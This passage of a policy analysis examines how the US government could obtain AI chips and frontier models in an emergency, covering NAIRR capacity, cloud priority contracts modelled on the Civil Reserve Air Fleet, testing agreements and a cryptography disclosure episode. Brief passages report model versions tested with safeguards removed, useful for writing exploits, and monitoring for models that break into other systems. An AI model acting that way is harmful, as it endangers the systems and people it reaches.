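The January slides list five university machines with Nvidia H100 chips or the closely related Grace Hopper: 456 chips at DeltaAI in Illinois, 136 at Expanse in San Diego, 80 at Bridges-2 in Pittsburgh, 608 at Vista in Texas and 80 at Anvil in Indiana. Together they have 1,360 chips, or 6.8 per cent of 20,000. Other machines have at least 904 of the older A100 chips. An A100 does AI arithmetic at roughly a third of the speed of an H100, so these add the equivalent of about 300 H100s.

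The table shows how long each pool would take to supply the 4.8 million chip-hours in the invented example. The last row uses Epoch AI's 2026 figures for the data centre that Anthropic agreed to rent.

| Pool | H100-equivalents | Share of 20,000 | Time to supply 4.8 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista, the largest of the five NAIRR machines | 608 | 3.0% | 329 days |
| All five machines | 1,360 | 6.8% | 147 days |
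| The five machines and the A100s | about 1,660 | 8.3% | 120 days |
| The data centre rented by Anthropic | about 300,000 | 1,500% | 16 hours |

The NAIRR figures are generous because they appear to count whole machines, some of which ACCESS also allocates, and would hold only if every other user stopped using them. They exclude the cloud time that companies donate, for which the slides give no quantities. Even if those donations provided several times the capacity of the university machines, the total would still be well short of 20,000.

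Buying enough chips to close the gap would be very expensive. Utah and private partners are spending $50 million over five years on a supercomputer with 264 Nvidia H200 chips, a later version of the H100. At the same cost per chip, 20,000 would cost about $3.8 billion, enough to rent that many for ten days more than 130 times. Utah's $50 million probably covers much more than hardware, and a bigger buyer would get a better price. The government might want such a machine for research, but a rare emergency would not justify buying it.

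### Whether it could still serve as a base

The best argument for using the NAIRR is that people use it every week and so notice its faults. By September 2026 it had connected about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states, up from just over 400 in its first 18 months. Some users also have relevant expertise. The first call for proposals favoured work on testing AI systems and making them harder to attack, and one University of Utah project studies how to detect misalignment in language models and make them more robust. In the invented example, such researchers might help check the repairs, though they would need vetting before seeing anything secret.

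The operations center will also have regular contact with the companies. The NSF expects it to attend a forum of private partners and to work with the technical staff who manage each company's contribution. These contacts may not have the authority to commit thousands of chips, but they would know who does.

The university machines have too few chips for the main repair work, but they could help at the beginning. If one copy of a model with public weights needed eight chips, 1,360 chips could run up to 170 copies, enough to start searching public code for flaws while a cloud company cleared more capacity. But a developer would be unlikely to put secret model weights on a university machine. Anthropic and OpenAI offer the NAIRR's users a service that runs elsewhere, so the university chips would be of little help in running their best models.

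Reliance on donations is a harder problem. A company can pause its contribution, and it is most likely to do so when chips are scarce, which is also when an emergency request would be hardest to fill. Companies were more generous during the 2020 crisis and might be again for a few weeks of modest use, but the government would be unwise to plan around that. The White House plan of July 2025 suggested a different role for the pilot, helping to develop spot and forward markets for compute. A forward contract sets a price now for something delivered later, so a mature market might let the government buy emergency capacity in advance, with the NAIRR's staff allocating it.

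The pilot's rules ask for open results, which is partly compatible with emergency work. A team that repairs widely used software could publish its findings after the vendors had distributed the fix, as security researchers often do, and this short delay would be a modest exception to the rules. Work with intelligence reports or a hospital's private records would be much harder, because security differs from one machine to the next and most of the resources are open to foreign citizens who work at American institutions. Converting a university centre into a secure site during a crisis would take too long, and doing it permanently would drive away some of the researchers whose daily use keeps the system working.

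The NAIRR is therefore best suited to a limited role. It could receive requests, find reviewers, give open projects their first few hundred chips and send larger or secret work to another supplier. This would cost little, but it would be useful only if that supplier had already agreed to take the work.

### The Genesis Mission and EuroHPC

The Department of Energy is the most obvious public supplier for larger jobs. It operates Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, three of the world's fastest supercomputers, and funds classified research, as the House Science Committee noted in January 2026. Each of the three has more than 30,000 accelerator chips, enough to fill the invented request. But the chips come from AMD and Intel, so a developer whose software runs on other hardware might need time to adapt it. El Capitan is also used mainly for nuclear weapons work, which the department would be reluctant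 to interrupt.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is meant to make such machines more useful for AI. The order directs the department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a single research platform, with help from companies. Bruch reported that Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the NAIRR's operations center, said the center would support the mission by giving more researchers a way to get computing and data. The platform could become a better source of emergency computing than the NAIRR because it combines large machines with staff who handle secrets. But the order appears to provide no procedure for urgent requests and no rule for displacing other users, so the department would have to improvise as it did in 2020, though with more machines already connected.

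Europe has gone further in providing for emergency access by law. EuroHPC, a joint undertaking of the European Union and participating countries, buys supercomputers and allocates time on them, normally through calls for proposals. Under the EU regulation that has governed it since 2021, the European Commission can request direct access for emergency and crisis management, so these projects do not have to compete in a call. The NAIRR lacks a named body that, like the Commission, can start the process.

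The machines are also large enough to be useful in an emergency. JUPITER, the EuroHPC system in Germany, has about 24,000 Grace Hopper chips. The EU shares time on each machine with the countries that helped pay for it. If the EU's share were half and emergency work could use only that share, the Commission could call on about 12,000 chips, nearly nine times as many as the NAIRR's five best machines have combined. The Commission would still need a model to run on them. The power to request a supercomputer does not oblige Anthropic, Google or OpenAI to supply a model, so the Commission would have to use one with public weights or reach a separate agreement with a developer.

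## Contracts for priority use of commercial data centres

Cloud companies own far more AI chips than any public research programme, and a government could sign priority access contracts with them in advance. Such a contract obliges a supplier to serve the government before other customers once a stated condition is met. In July 2025 the White House recommended that the Pentagon seek these agreements. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon had signed one by December 2026, or that Congress had required or specifically funded one.

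### The recommendation and what followed

In a single sentence, the White House's AI Action Plan recommends that the Pentagon prioritise agreements with cloud companies and other operators to "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency" (quoted from AGORA's copy). The agreements are meant to prepare the department for "a significant conflict". The sentence gives no deadline, quantity or budget.

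The White House's AI Action Plan only recommends actions and is not an executive order, as Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* pointed out on the day of its release. It gave cloud companies no new obligations. Some early coverage made it sound more definite, such as Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts, in the race* (2025), which reported that the plan "grants" the Pentagon priority access in a crisis.

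The Pentagon already had a large cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* defines "elastic" service as the ability to expand quickly without worrying about capacity planning. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary software but not for AI chips when they are in short supply. The suppliers must also begin government-directed changes to their equipment within eight hours when a serious security flaw or a national security need arises. An official might try to use this clause to meet a sudden demand for chips, but a supplier could fairly object that it covers control of the equipment, not priority access to it.

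In September 2026 the Pentagon invited bids for a successor cloud contract worth up to $21.6 billion over as long as ten years. Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) describes a broad purchase of infrastructure, platforms and software, and does not mention emergency priority. A priority clause would fit naturally in this contract or in its companion for smaller suppliers, which the Pentagon expects to put out for bids in early 2027.

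The defence act for fiscal 2026 set mandatory timelines for approving cloud-hosted systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Faster approvals would help in an emergency, but they don't give the Pentagon a right to use companies' chips. The bill for fiscal 2027 was still before Congress in early December.

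In August 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, was still proposing a "Strategic Compute Reserve" of pre-negotiated access to commercial data centres, which is further evidence that no such reserve existed, at least publicly. SCSP (2026) compared the proposed reserve to the military's reserve of airliners.

Other projects would add capacity but not priority use. *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Amazon and Nvidia plan federal AI facilities with 100,000 chips. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Army offered to lease land at nine bases to companies that would build data centres with their own power supply. The Army could ask for priority use of those data centres in place of some of the rent, but it does not seem to have done so.

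### How the military reserves airliners

The usual model for a priority contract is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a group of American airlines that have promised aircraft to the military for emergencies. According to the encyclopedia article *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, the government created it in 1952 as a more orderly way to obtain aircraft, after commandeering civilian planes for the Berlin Airlift. The fleet had 450 aircraft in 2022. Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* notes that its legal foundation is the Defense Production Act, so the government has a power to compel even though the airlines make their promises voluntarily.

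In return, member airlines can compete for the military's peacetime charter and cargo business. An activated airline still operates its own aircraft with its own crews, but the military decides where they fly. The U.S. Air Force reviews the carriers every six months, inspects aircraft before flights, and sends experienced pilots to observe from the cockpit.

The fleet has three stages, each larger than the one before. The head of US Transportation Command activates them with the approval of the Secretary of Defense.

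| Stage | Intended for | Time to have aircraft ready once the military assigns a mission | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Minor regional crisis | 24 hours | August 1990, February 2003, August 2021 |
| II | Major regional crisis | 24 hours | January 1991 |
| III | National mobilisation | 48 hours | None |

The largest activations were in 1990–91, for the Gulf War. Commercial airlines carried more than 60 per cent of the troops who travelled by air and about a quarter of the air cargo. But airlines complained of gaps in their insurance and feared losing customers to rivals that had promised fewer aircraft. The government later tied more of its peacetime travel business to membership. In 2003 it activated 47 passenger aircraft and no cargo aircraft for the invasion of Iraq.

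The most recent activation was in 2021, for the evacuation of Afghanistan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force's Commercial Reserve Fleet Moves Out of Pilot Phase*. Six airlines supplied 18 aircraft to carry evacuees onward from bases outside Afghanistan, which freed military aircraft to fly into Kabul. Kabul fell on 15 August, the Pentagon activated the fleet on 22 August, and the evacuation ended on 30 August. The government was slower than the airlines, and a week's delay in activation limits the value of a 24-hour notice period.

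In *The Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Chenoweth (1990) used the fleet to consider how the military might reserve commercial satellites. Chenoweth noted that stricter terms make each promised aircraft more useful but make airlines less willing to promise any. A computing contract would involve the same trade-off.

### Where the comparison fails

The Space Force has since tried to build a satellite version of the air fleet, and its experience suggests that a new reserve should not copy that fleet too closely. Richard Kniseley, who ran its commercial space office, told Defense One (2024) that the military cannot confine commercial satellites to peaceful areas as it can airliners, because satellites pass over China and Russia all the time. In Federal Times' *US has planes, boats on call for emergencies. Why not satellites* (2023), David Gauthier, a former official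 at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, doubted that a space reserve would operate like the existing fleets. The programme was only leaving its pilot phase as the Space Force prepared to award contracts in 2026, about three years after Gauthier's comments, and a computing reserve could easily take as long.

Data centres, like satellites, serve military and civilian users at the same time. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) points out that the Pentagon's cloud depends on the same commercial power and servers as industry. An attack or a shortage of parts could therefore reduce the supply of computing just as the government asked for more. An AI developer may also restrict what the government does with its model, whereas an airline can carry soldiers without taking a position on their mission.

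The biggest difference is probably that the Pentagon has less bargaining power with cloud companies than with airlines. Military business can be a large part of a charter airline's income. By September 2026, the Pentagon had ordered about $1 billion of services under its current cloud contract, of which Amazon received $564 million. Over almost four years, Amazon's share comes to about $150 million a year, while its cloud business took in more than $100 billion in 2024.

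Even if the Pentagon spent the new contract's full ceiling, it would pay all suppliers combined an average of $2.16 billion a year. Anthropic's 2026 lease alone is worth up to $15 billion a year. The Pentagon has other cloud contracts, but peacetime business is unlikely to persuade a big cloud company to interrupt customers like Anthropic. The government would probably have to pay separately for a promise of priority use.

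### The trigger, the chips and the notice

A workable contract needs a narrower trigger than "a national emergency". Dozens of declared national emergencies are in force in the United States, and the oldest, concerning Iran, dates from 1979. If any of them could trigger the contract, the Pentagon could claim priority at any time, and suppliers would charge more as a result. The hypothetical cyberattack on hospitals also might not count as a "significant conflict", and the Department of Homeland Security would probably lead the response. A better trigger would be a written finding by a named official that a specific emergency needs more computing than the government can buy normally. The finding would expire after, say, 30 days. The contract would also allow the Pentagon to activate it for another department.

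The contract should define capacity by the work the chips can do, because suppliers replace chips every few years. It should also specify the memory, the network connections and the models that the chips must be able to run. Chips running many copies of a model do not all have to be in one building. Each copy might need eight chips close together, so 20,000 chips could come from several data centres. This commitment is easier to meet than one to provide chips for a single huge training run.

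Notice could vary by stage, as it does for airliners. The numbers below are illustrative, and each total includes the stage before it.

| Stage | Chips | Notice | Work that gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 4 hours | Jobs whose owners bought interruptible time at a discount |
| 2 | 20,000 | 72 hours | Other batch jobs, then training runs |
| 3 | Agreed at the time | 14 days | Live services that can move elsewhere or run more slowly |

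In the invented example, with everything else ready, the cloud company took 14 days to clear the chips and the repairs ended on day 30. Under these terms, officials would activate the first two stages on day 3. The trial at one hospital would run on the first 2,000 chips while the company cleared the rest, and the repairs would end on day 16.

Officials would also have to agree on a price and an order form beforehand. An order under the current cloud contract takes an average of 45 business days to award, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and technology. That is about 63 calendar days, longer than the 58 days the entire improvised response took in the example. An urgent order would surely move faster, but officials should know how much faster before an attack.

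### Whose work stops first

Computing capacity is scarce, so an activation mostly means stopping somebody else's work. Training runs are relatively easy to stop because developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights and the other information needed to resume training from that point. If a run on 20,000 chips saved a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a sudden stop would waste 15 minutes of work on average, or 5,000 chip-hours. With a few minutes' warning, the developer could save a new checkpoint and lose almost no work.

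A batch job, such as summarising a million documents overnight, is easier still to interrupt, because the computer works through a queue and nobody is waiting for any particular answer. Cloud companies already sell interruptible time for such work at a large discount. Amazon normally gives two minutes' warning before an interruption, and Google gives 30 seconds. Some factories buy cheaper electricity by agreeing to similar interruptions.

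Live services are much harder to interrupt because someone is waiting for each answer. If a hospital uses a model to read scans, taking the chips that run it could harm the patients the emergency response is meant to protect. The supplier could slow down some services or move them to a smaller model, but it would first need to know which ones are critical. Customers would have to register critical uses in advance, and the supplier would need to check them, since every customer has a reason to call its work critical.

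Even if checkpoints save its progress, a developer that loses its chips for ten days may release its next model ten days late. The supplier could do much more damage by taking the wrong chips. If a run used 300,000 chips in close coordination and could not continue on 280,000, taking 20,000 would stop the whole run. At the price Anthropic agreed to pay, a ten-day stop would waste about $411 million in rent, fifteen times the rent on the chips the government needed. The contract should therefore identify separate clusters, or runs that can continue on fewer chips.

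Existing customers have not agreed to let the supplier interrupt their service. The supplier could add interruption terms when it signs or renews a contract, but some of the largest leases last for years. Until those leases expire, it would have to negotiate with the customers or leave their capacity out of the reserve. A compulsory order under the Defense Production Act might override their contracts, but relying on one would destroy much of the goodwill that a voluntary agreement is meant to preserve.

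### How secret the work is

Much of the commercial supply is unsuitable for classified work. Commercial AI clouds have large shared regions that customers reach over the internet, whereas classified work needs approved buildings, cleared staff and isolation from public networks (The Next Web, 2026). The government cannot create those conditions by displacing other customers.

The existing supply of AI chips for classified networks is small. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) describes how US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, dealt with a shortage in 2025 by acquiring 28 H100 chips. Its chief data officer said that, as far as they knew, this was more than anyone else in the department had for classified networks. A classified version of the invented request would need about 700 times as many.

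Recent wartime demand was modest by commercial standards. During the first 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, daily use of AI on classified systems rose by 4,425 per cent to a peak of 20 billion tokens, according to SCSP. A token is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. Processing 20 billion tokens a day would take about 230 chips if each handled 1,000 tokens a second, or about 2,300 if each handled 100. Speeds vary a lot between models, but a big cloud company could easily have found that many chips if security had not mattered. SCSP expects a war with China to need far more than the Pentagon has planned for.

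SCSP wants the government to secure and certify commercial data centres in peacetime so that they can switch to classified work in a war. The Pentagon's current cloud suppliers have a head start because their facilities needed at least interim Top Secret clearance when they won the contract. But it is difficult to certify a building that ordinary customers still use, and the restrictions on staff and networks would raise its daily running costs. According to Mahmood, the Pentagon is drafting security standards for new data centres, from which suppliers should at least learn what they would have to build.

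Returning the chips to their usual customers also takes planning. One way to protect the government's data is to encrypt everything it stores and then destroy the key, which leaves the data unreadable. Security officials might not accept that for the most sensitive material.

Vetted engineers could do most of the hospital repairs in a restricted part of a commercial cloud, since the work would not need full classification. The government could reserve a small classified pool of chips for intelligence about the attackers. Requiring the highest security level for all 20,000 chips would rule out most of the market.

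### What priority would cost

Renting 20,000 chips for ten days (4.8 million chip-hours) would cost $27.4 million at about $5.71 per chip-hour, the rate that Epoch AI's figures imply for Anthropic's lease. Anthropic was renting in bulk for the long term, so a government that needs chips at short notice should expect to pay more.

Keeping the same 20,000 chips idle for a year would take 175.2 million chip-hours and cost about $1 billion, or 36.5 times as much. Idle chips use less electricity, so the cost would be somewhat lower.

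The cost of a priority contract falls between these two amounts. Suppose the government pays a yearly fee of 5 per cent of the chips' rental value. In an emergency it also pays the normal rent, plus an equal amount to compensate the customers who gave up their chips. The table compares the options over a ten-year period that includes one ten-day emergency.

| Arrangement | Each year | Extra for the emergency | Ten-year total |
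|---|---|---|---|
| No arrangement | Nothing | $27 million, if a supplier has chips | $27 million |
| Priority contract | $50 million | $55 million | $555 million |
| Idle reserve | $1 billion | Nothing | $10 billion |

The 5 per cent fee is an assumption, and no public market gives a better figure. In July 2025 market sources told MeriTalk that the spot and forward markets for computing the White House wanted did not yet exist. The fee may be generous. If the chance of an emergency is one in ten each year, expected compensation to displaced customers is under $3 million a year, so most of the $50 million would have to pay for other things, such as certified buildings, staff on call and the restrictions on how the supplier can sell its chips. A government that needed only unclassified computing should be able to negotiate a lower fee.

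The government could also rent chips all year and use them for its own less urgent work. The planned federal facilities from Amazon and Nvidia would have five times as many chips as the example requires. If agencies agreed beforehand which of their jobs would stop in an emergency, the government could respond without displacing commercial customers. This would be better than an idle reserve if the agencies have $1 billion a year of useful work for 20,000 chips, and if some of that work remains interruptible.

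### Making sure the chips are there

A cloud company has an incentive to promise more than it can deliver, because it collects the fee every year and may never have to supply the chips. The emergency is also likely to come when the company has the least capacity to spare. In a cyberattack, for example, banks and power companies will be looking for defensive models at the same time as the government. The company might even promise the same chips to several agencies or governments.

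A cloud company's spare capacity is harder to verify than an airliner, which has a registration number and can be inspected in person. The capacity is an entry in the company's own scheduling software. The contract should therefore name the data centres, prohibit the company from promising the same chips twice, and give government auditors access to the records.

Tests would be a stronger check. At the same rental price, an unannounced six-hour test of 2,000 chips would cost about $69,000, or less than $1 million a year if the government ran one every month. A full test of 20,000 chips for one day would cost $2.7 million before compensation. The contract could require a supplier that failed a test to repay that year's fee, which would make a false promise much less attractive.

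The Space Force held a two-day wargame in July 2025, the second in a series, to rehearse mobilising its satellite reserve, according to *Space Force rehearses mobilization of private satellite assets during orbital emergencies* (Erwin, 2025). A wargame can test whether people agree on their roles, but not whether a supplier can clear thousands of chips in three days.

Tests do not help if the supplier is the one attacked. Amazon and Microsoft have received 83 per cent of the spending under the Pentagon's current cloud contract, so a failure at either could remove much of the computing the department relies on. One remedy is to have three suppliers promise 10,000 chips each, so the government could lose any one supplier and still have 20,000 chips. This would raise the yearly fee in the example from $50 million to $75 million. The arrangement would work only if the model could run on all three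 clouds, which the cloud companies cannot promise without the developer's agreement.

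## Government access to frontier models before and during an emergency

Even with priority use of a data centre, the government would still have to get a model from its developer. By December 2026 US agencies had three main routes to frontier models: testing agreements with the Commerce Department, a voluntary preview of unreleased models under Executive Order 14409, and contracts to run models on classified military networks. Only the military contracts supply models mainly for everyday work. None of the three has a published procedure for activating emergency use.

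| Route | What officials receive | Purpose | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department agreements | Models before and after release, some with safeguards reduced or removed | Testing and research | Continuing |
| Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | Unreleased models with advanced cyber capabilities | Security review and choosing early users | Up to 30 days per model |
| Classified-network agreements | Models running on secure military networks | "Lawful operational use" | Continuing |

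### Testing at the Commerce Department

Anthropic and OpenAI have had testing agreements with the Commerce Department since 2024. In May 2026 the department's testing body, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The two older agreements continue with updated terms, according to a spokesperson cited in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

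By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI staff also study versions with reduced or removed safeguards, to see what the underlying model can do, and can test in classified environments. Many tests need only an interface to the model, but a test on an isolated network would need a copy of the weights on that network.

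A version without safeguards could be very useful for responding to the hypothetical attack on hospitals. Engineers often confirm that a flaw is real by writing a working attack on it, and a publicly released model may refuse to write one. CAISI also has contacts at all five developers and some staff who have worked with the developers' models.

However, the agreements cover testing and research, which need few chips. Before CAISI could share its access with a repair team, each developer would have to accept the new purpose and provide much more computing power. The Commerce Secretary could propose these changes now in an amendment that specifies which official may request access, the permitted purposes and the maximum duration. Having the amendment in place could save much of the three weeks spent negotiating in the hypothetical response.

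### A 30-day preview of unreleased models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order tells several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that breaks foreign codes and protects classified networks, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".

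Under the order, the developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the release to partners, not before the public release as news reports often count them, so officials could have a model well before the public does.

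On 4 August, the White House presented a group of AI companies with a framework for carrying this out. The companies agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

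Developers were reportedly told to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and the developers' employees would have limited access. These restrictions make theft harder but could slow an emergency response, because those employees know best how the models behave.

The preview could give the government an unreleased model at short notice. If six developers each submitted three models a year for the full 30 days, the reviews would total 540 days a year, and officials would have one or two unreleased models on an average day. If the reviews began at random times, officials would have none on a little under a quarter of days.

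But the preview is for review, and the order provides for restrictions on how officials use the model. The NSA's director can designate a model as covered but cannot use the preview to repair software without the developer's consent. An emergency clause would have to permit defensive use, let the developer's engineers back in, and extend access beyond day 30. It would also have to provide more computing power, since a copy running on only enough chips for a review could not search the software of thousands of hospitals.

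### Early access for defenders

Another part of the order, which comes closer to emergency supply, directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defence agency, to help others obtain security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The intended users include federal agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. In the invented example, CISA could cite this provision when asking a developer to admit a hospital repair team. But the order does not set aside money for the service or oblige a developer to provide it.

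Anthropic has tried a private version of early access in Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to its Mythos model before such capabilities became widely available. Mythos is strong at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the project found them much faster than anyone repaired them. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

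On those figures, the maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent. This may understate the project's value, because repairs take time and some of the 217 may have been especially dangerous. Still, it suggests that a government could obtain an excellent model within a day and make little difference if nobody was ready to test and install the repairs. A long list of known but unrepaired flaws is also worth stealing.

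The order addresses this problem with a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the Treasury Department was to form with other agencies by 2 July 2026. AI companies and infrastructure operators can take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws so that participants do not interfere with each other, verify reported flaws, and prioritize and distribute repairs.

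In an emergency, the Treasury could move hospital software to the front of the queue without creating anything new. It would need a current list of the software hospitals use, and engineers to help maintainers who cannot keep up. Many maintainers of widely used software are volunteers, and a priority label from the Treasury would not give them more time. The order also expands federal hiring of cybersecurity specialists, but those recruits may not be available to help outside the government.

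### Models on classified military networks

The Pentagon has agreements with eight companies to run AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The Pentagon announced that the companies would supply resources for two classified environments, Impact Levels 6 and 7. Before these agreements, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI system permitted in classified settings, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Anthropic is not among the eight because of its dispute with the Pentagon over usage terms.

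This is the most complete standing arrangement of the three. The agreements allow operational use, so staff can use the models without first converting a testing agreement. Using several suppliers also makes the department less dependent on any one of them. Its personnel are getting practice too, as more than 1.3 million had used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in five months.

In a military emergency, the Secretary of Defense could probably redirect the models to a new task without a new contract. Getting enough chips would be harder, because the Pentagon has few on classified networks.

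Access through a classified network is less suitable for a civilian emergency. Most of the engineers who maintain hospital software cannot enter such a network, and moving the software in and the repairs out would each add security checks.

The parties might also disagree about the terms. OpenAI rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to its *Our agreement with the Department of War*. Repairing a hospital's software would not come near these limits, but searching Americans' internet traffic for the attackers might, and officials would want to know in advance who decides whether it is allowed. The full text of the OpenAI and Google agreements is not public, as MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review* noted, so outsiders cannot tell whether the parties have settled this.

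### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The two-page accord concerns the companies' internal controls and does not promise the government any models or computing.

Under the accord described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies that sign should monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended behaviour, such as breaking into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

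Trump also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the vice chairs, would build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and other problems.

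On 3 December the six companies accepted deadlines under the accord. They are to hire outside auditors and draft plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of 2026, and their board committees are to meet by 31 January 2027. There is still no clear penalty for missing a deadline, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

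The task force could still speed up emergency access. Its reporting system could warn officials that they will soon need a model, and its chair could help decide which agency leads, which took three days in the invented example. Officials and company leaders also get to know each other through regular meetings, and such relationships helped the COVID-19 consortium start quickly.

To turn the accord into a supply arrangement, the companies would have to add promises about models, staff and response times. The cloud companies would also have to join, because Amazon and Microsoft, which own a large share of the chips, are not among the six signatories. The task force could still propose these changes, since it has until mid-February 2027 to finish its initial work.

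### The cryptography discoveries

In early December 2026 the public learned of a possible threat to encryption that officials and developers had been discussing privately for months. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that take an attacker too long to solve. Anthropic and OpenAI researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, according to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. The companies said they had promptly told the government.

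*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in private discussions that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the research and use it to break encryption itself.

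The public part of the response was confusing, partly because Anthropic published other encryption research at almost the same time. On 30 November it released results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some newer standards designed to resist future quantum computers. These results were unrelated to the weaknesses that the companies kept secret. Anthropic had shared the results with the government and outside cryptographers before publishing them, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

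On 2 December the NSA urged the owners of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to the newer encryption standards. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, but said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The two messages are compatible, since replacing encryption takes years and an attacker can store encrypted data now to read later. But many readers found it hard to tell how worried they should be.

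Eight technology companies backed the warning after private briefings, according to *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (Political Wire, 2026). "Yes, we were briefed on something," said Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare. "Yes, it's a big deal." Other specialists urged calm. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

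Neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards, so people guessed. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected several guesses. In one, a security expert reported that a reliable source considered a widely used standard "broken", but warned that cryptographers use that word differently from most people. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply.

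The companies' joint statement of 5 December was partly meant to calm people. In it, they confirmed that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the government's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat. The White House circulated the statement with one from Clayton, who linked the companies' cooperation to the accord. Johnson (2026) called the whole disclosure process "messy and confusing" in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*.

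The private reporting seems to have worked much better than the public announcements. The companies told officials about a serious problem well before the public knew, and no court order or statute required them to. Anthropic took part even though the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, had labelled it a supply-chain risk. This is encouraging evidence for voluntary contacts but weaker evidence for emergency access, because the companies supplied findings and advice, and there is no public account of officials using the unreleased models to measure the threat or repair anything.

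Emergency access could have helped the government learn how close an attack was. A few mathematicians might have worked on a secure network with the models that found the weaknesses and a large amount of computing power to run them. The request to pause suggests that officials were at least as concerned about the danger of continuing the research as about learning how close an attack was. A standing agreement could have let a small team continue under strict security while the companies stopped their own work.

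Frontier models could also help replace the old encryption, which mostly means finding it in old software, changing the code and testing the result. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. An executive order from June gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and 2035 for the rest, although officials now want to move faster. Small hospitals will probably take even longer. CISA has the task of helping such organisations obtain frontier models, and this work would be a good use of them.

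### Secrecy

The White House did not make clear why it withheld the August framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that rules meant to protect the public cannot work if only technology companies know them.

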